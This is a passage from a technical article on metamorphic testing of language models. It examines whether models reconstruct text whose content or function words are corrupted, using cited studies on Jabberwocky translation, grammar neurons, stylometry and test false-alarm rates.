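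A harder version replaced every content word with "BLANK", so the text no longer showed which words were repeated. By a count of the published text, 26 of the 70 words remained, such as "if", "with", "over any" and "from". Gemini 3 Pro still produced a passage about federal law overriding state law. It also named Massachusetts, the state in the original, although nothing in those 26 words indicates that state. The model may have recognised the passage or recalled a similar dispute. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas acknowledge that the passage may have been in the training data, but point out that no model restored the original's example of hearing-aid labels, which suggests that the models reconstructed the passage from general knowledge.

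One test used a sports article on the day it appeared, to rule out memory of the text itself. The article discusses a trade involving an American football player named Smith, who had "88 receptions for 884 yards" in the previous season. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated this phrase back from the Jabberwocky version, "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". The model did less well with names and opinions, changing the Dolphins to the Eagles and seven years of "relative mediocrity" to seasons of "steady growth".

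In a third example, a Reddit user had asked whether a kind of Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the Jabberwocky version into a question about the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers put the word "Netherlands" back, o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef, with nearly all the details of the original. Because a single surviving content word can reveal so much, a tester who corrupts content words has to corrupt all of them, especially the names that spaCy tags separately.

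These are selected examples, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also plot the similarity between the original and restored text for 150 other passages from fiction, podcasts and scripts. They measure similarity with embeddings, which may not reflect a change from "mediocrity" to "growth". The models were also told to translate, and a classifier given Jabberwocky text without explanation may not restore it.

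### Why a restored text violates MR-5

Suppose a tester asks a model questions about the sports article, corrupts the content words, and asks the same questions again. If the model restores the text as Gemini did and answers from the result, it gives these answers:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the restored text | MR-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport is this about? | American football | American football | violated |
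| How many receptions did he make? | 88 | 88 | violated |
| How long is the new contract? | one year | one year | violated |
| Which team did he play for? | the Dolphins | the Eagles | holds |
| How good were his earlier seasons? | mediocre | steadily improving | holds |

The three violations are the model's best answers, because each is a reasonable conclusion from the text that was left. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced words but kept the digits, so the number of receptions was still in the text. The model could infer the sport from the two numbers and the phrase between them. It could infer "one year" from the structure of the sentence, in which somebody is offered a something-long something for 12 million dollars.

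For the last two questions, MR-5 holds because the model guessed wrong. The answer "the Dolphins" would have been suspicious, since nothing in the corrupted text points to that team. MR-5 can therefore detect a model that relies on memory, but only with questions whose answers are removed along with the content words.

The same problem occurs with images when an inpainting program restores the hidden object from traces at the edge of the hole. In text, grammar provides such traces everywhere, and the model under test can use them to restore the hidden words itself.

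A tester could have a second language model restore the corrupted text and answer each question, then drop the questions that it still gets right. This would remove the first three rows of the table. The screening works best if the second model is at least as capable as the one under test, because a weaker model might fail to restore something that the stronger one can.

### When the content words are the background

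For some tasks, the answer should stay the same without the content words. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) gave six models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, ten examples with answers and then asked them whether sentences were grammatical. One ungrammatical sentence was "a woman reads chapter a". Some grammars followed the phrase structure of English, Italian or Japanese, and others followed artificial rules about word position, such as making "doesn't" the fifth word.

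The researchers then found that the neurons that most affected judgements about natural grammars largely differed from those that most affected judgements about the artificial rules. Switching off the neurons for natural grammars lowered accuracy on those grammars more than on the artificial ones. The same neurons influenced judgements about sentences made of invented words, so the models seem to process sentence structure partly independently of vocabulary.

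This evidence is about the models' internals and doesn't show how many answers changed, but it does show that the judgement should stay the same when the content words change. "A woman reads chapter a" is wrong whatever nouns the tester puts in. MR-5 would penalise a model for correctly keeping the same judgement. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) relies on the same fact when it replaces words in annotated English sentences with invented words of the same grammatical type and keeps each sentence's original structure as the correct answer for its Jabberwocky version.

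Models vary widely in how well they handle unfamiliar vocabulary. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, which they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts contained rules but no sample outputs. In one task, the models had to translate between two of these languages, applying about 15 rules at once. Every model came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. In a harder version that used mainly digits and punctuation, the median similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

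These tasks ask a model to produce text in an invented language, whereas MR-5 corrupts the text that a model reads, so the results are only indirect evidence about MR-5. They suggest that models will differ widely in how much they recover from the same Jabberwocky text. If so, the most capable models could violate MR-5 most often. The most accurate image classifiers likewise tended to violate the corrupting relation more often, perhaps because they could recognise an object from its surroundings.

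Another task shows a side effect of strange words in a prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues listed rare letter pairs in two prompts. They told the model to write a story in a language built from these pairs in one prompt, and an ordinary English story in the other. The table gives the median share of the output's letter pairs that came from the list.

| Model | Told to use the pairs | Told to write ordinary English | No list in the prompt |
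|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| OLMo | 70.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 62.9% | 2.1% | 0% |

These models mostly followed the instruction, but the list's presence alone slightly changed their English. Invented words in a follow-up input might also appear in a free-text answer, which would lower the tester's similarity score for a reason unrelated to the answer's meaning.

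### Recognising authors from either kind of word

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, altered content words and function words separately. For each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, they trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on that author's books. With intact text, every model predicted a held-out book by its own author better than it predicted the other authors' books, in all ten training runs.

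They repeated the whole procedure with altered books. In one version, they replaced every function word with a single marker, and in another, they replaced every content word with a marker. In a third, they kept only the part of speech of each word.

| What the text kept | Authors whose patterns the models reliably learned |
|---|---|
| everything | 8 of 8 |
| content words | 6 of 8 |
| function words | 5 of 8 |
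| parts of speech | 3 of 8 |

Models trained on content words and models trained on function words were both significantly worse at telling authors apart than models trained on intact text. The content-word and function-word models did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.10), although an experiment with eight authors would detect only a large difference.

Content words and function words both carry evidence about who wrote a text. A good model could therefore violate MR-6 by changing its answer when the tester corrupts the function words, or violate MR-5 by keeping its answer when the tester corrupts the content words.

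The figures show what the models learned from altered books and do not directly measure violations of MR-5 or MR-6. A model trained on intact books might rely mainly on one class of words, even though either class would be enough to identify the author. "Content words alone" is also not quite accurate, because the markers show where the function words stood and how many there were. To test MR-5 and MR-6, Stropkay and colleagues would have to give altered books to the models trained on intact ones and check whether the models still matched each book to the same author.

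### Failure rates and false alarms

Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations and four datasets. The outputs violated the relation in about 99,000 tests. Of the violations they checked manually, 62% were real faults. If that sample is representative, about 61,000 of all the violations were real faults and about 38,000 were false alarms.

The violation rate for a single relation can be far from the average, as the high rate for removing keywords showed. Cho and colleagues single out three relations for many failures and few false alarms, and two of these have more exact expectations than MR-5. One swaps two people or things in a text about how they are related, after which the answer should be the opposite relationship, such as "child" instead of "parent". The other puts nouns and adjectives in capitals, after which the predicted sentiment should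 be stronger. A tester who knows how the answer should change can reject more wrong answers than one who only expects it to be different.

For comparison, Cho and colleagues also checked the models' answers against human labels. This method found more faults than the metamorphic tests but missed some that those tests detected. A label covers only the source input, so if the model answers that input correctly but fails on the follow-up input, only the metamorphic test reveals the fault.

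Testers can try to prevent false alarms by checking each edit before running the test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* does this for small classifiers of film reviews, news articles and software issue reports. The classifiers were 83% to 96% accurate on the unaltered texts. An explanation method first finds the words that most affected the classifier's answer. A language model then deletes or weakens the most influential word, or adds a distracting one. In one example, "superb" acting becomes "good" acting, and the label should stay the same.

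If "superb" were the only content word the tester corrupted, MR-5 would instead require a different result from this edit. Whether the result should differ depends on how much of the meaning survives. "Good" still expresses praise, but an invented word in its place would express nothing.

Before an edited text counts as a test, it has to pass two automatic checks. For the first, another model estimates whether the original text x and the edited text x′ imply each other, and the score is the lower of the two probabilities:

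min[P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x)].

The second check compares how surprising the two texts are to a language model. If L is the average surprise per token, the measure is

L(x′) − L(x),

and a large increase means that the edit has made the text unnatural.

With this procedure, the researchers found 2.30 times as many verified failures as with edits that did not use explanations. A verified failure is a changed label on a text that passed both checks. This figure does not measure the false-alarm rate, but human annotators agreed that most of the accepted edits had preserved the correct label. The failures also showed that some classifiers depended too much on names. MR-6 would not have exposed this weakness, because names are content words and it keeps those in place.

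A doubtful edit can still score well on the automatic checks. One published example changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The pair scores 0.65 on mutual implication, not far below the 0.74 for the sentence in which "superb" became "good". A classifier that changes its label to "negative" after this edit may well be right.

The check for natural wording would also reject most of the edits that MR-5 and MR-6 require. In the published examples, the measure rises by 0.05 to 0.25. If the measure uses natural logarithms, an increase of 0.25 makes each token about 1.3 times less likely on average. Jabberwocky text, or a sentence without function words, could easily raise it by 2 or 3, which makes each token 7 to 20 times less likely. To keep this safeguard, a tester has to replace words with other real words that fit the sentence, and then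 check what the new sentence means.
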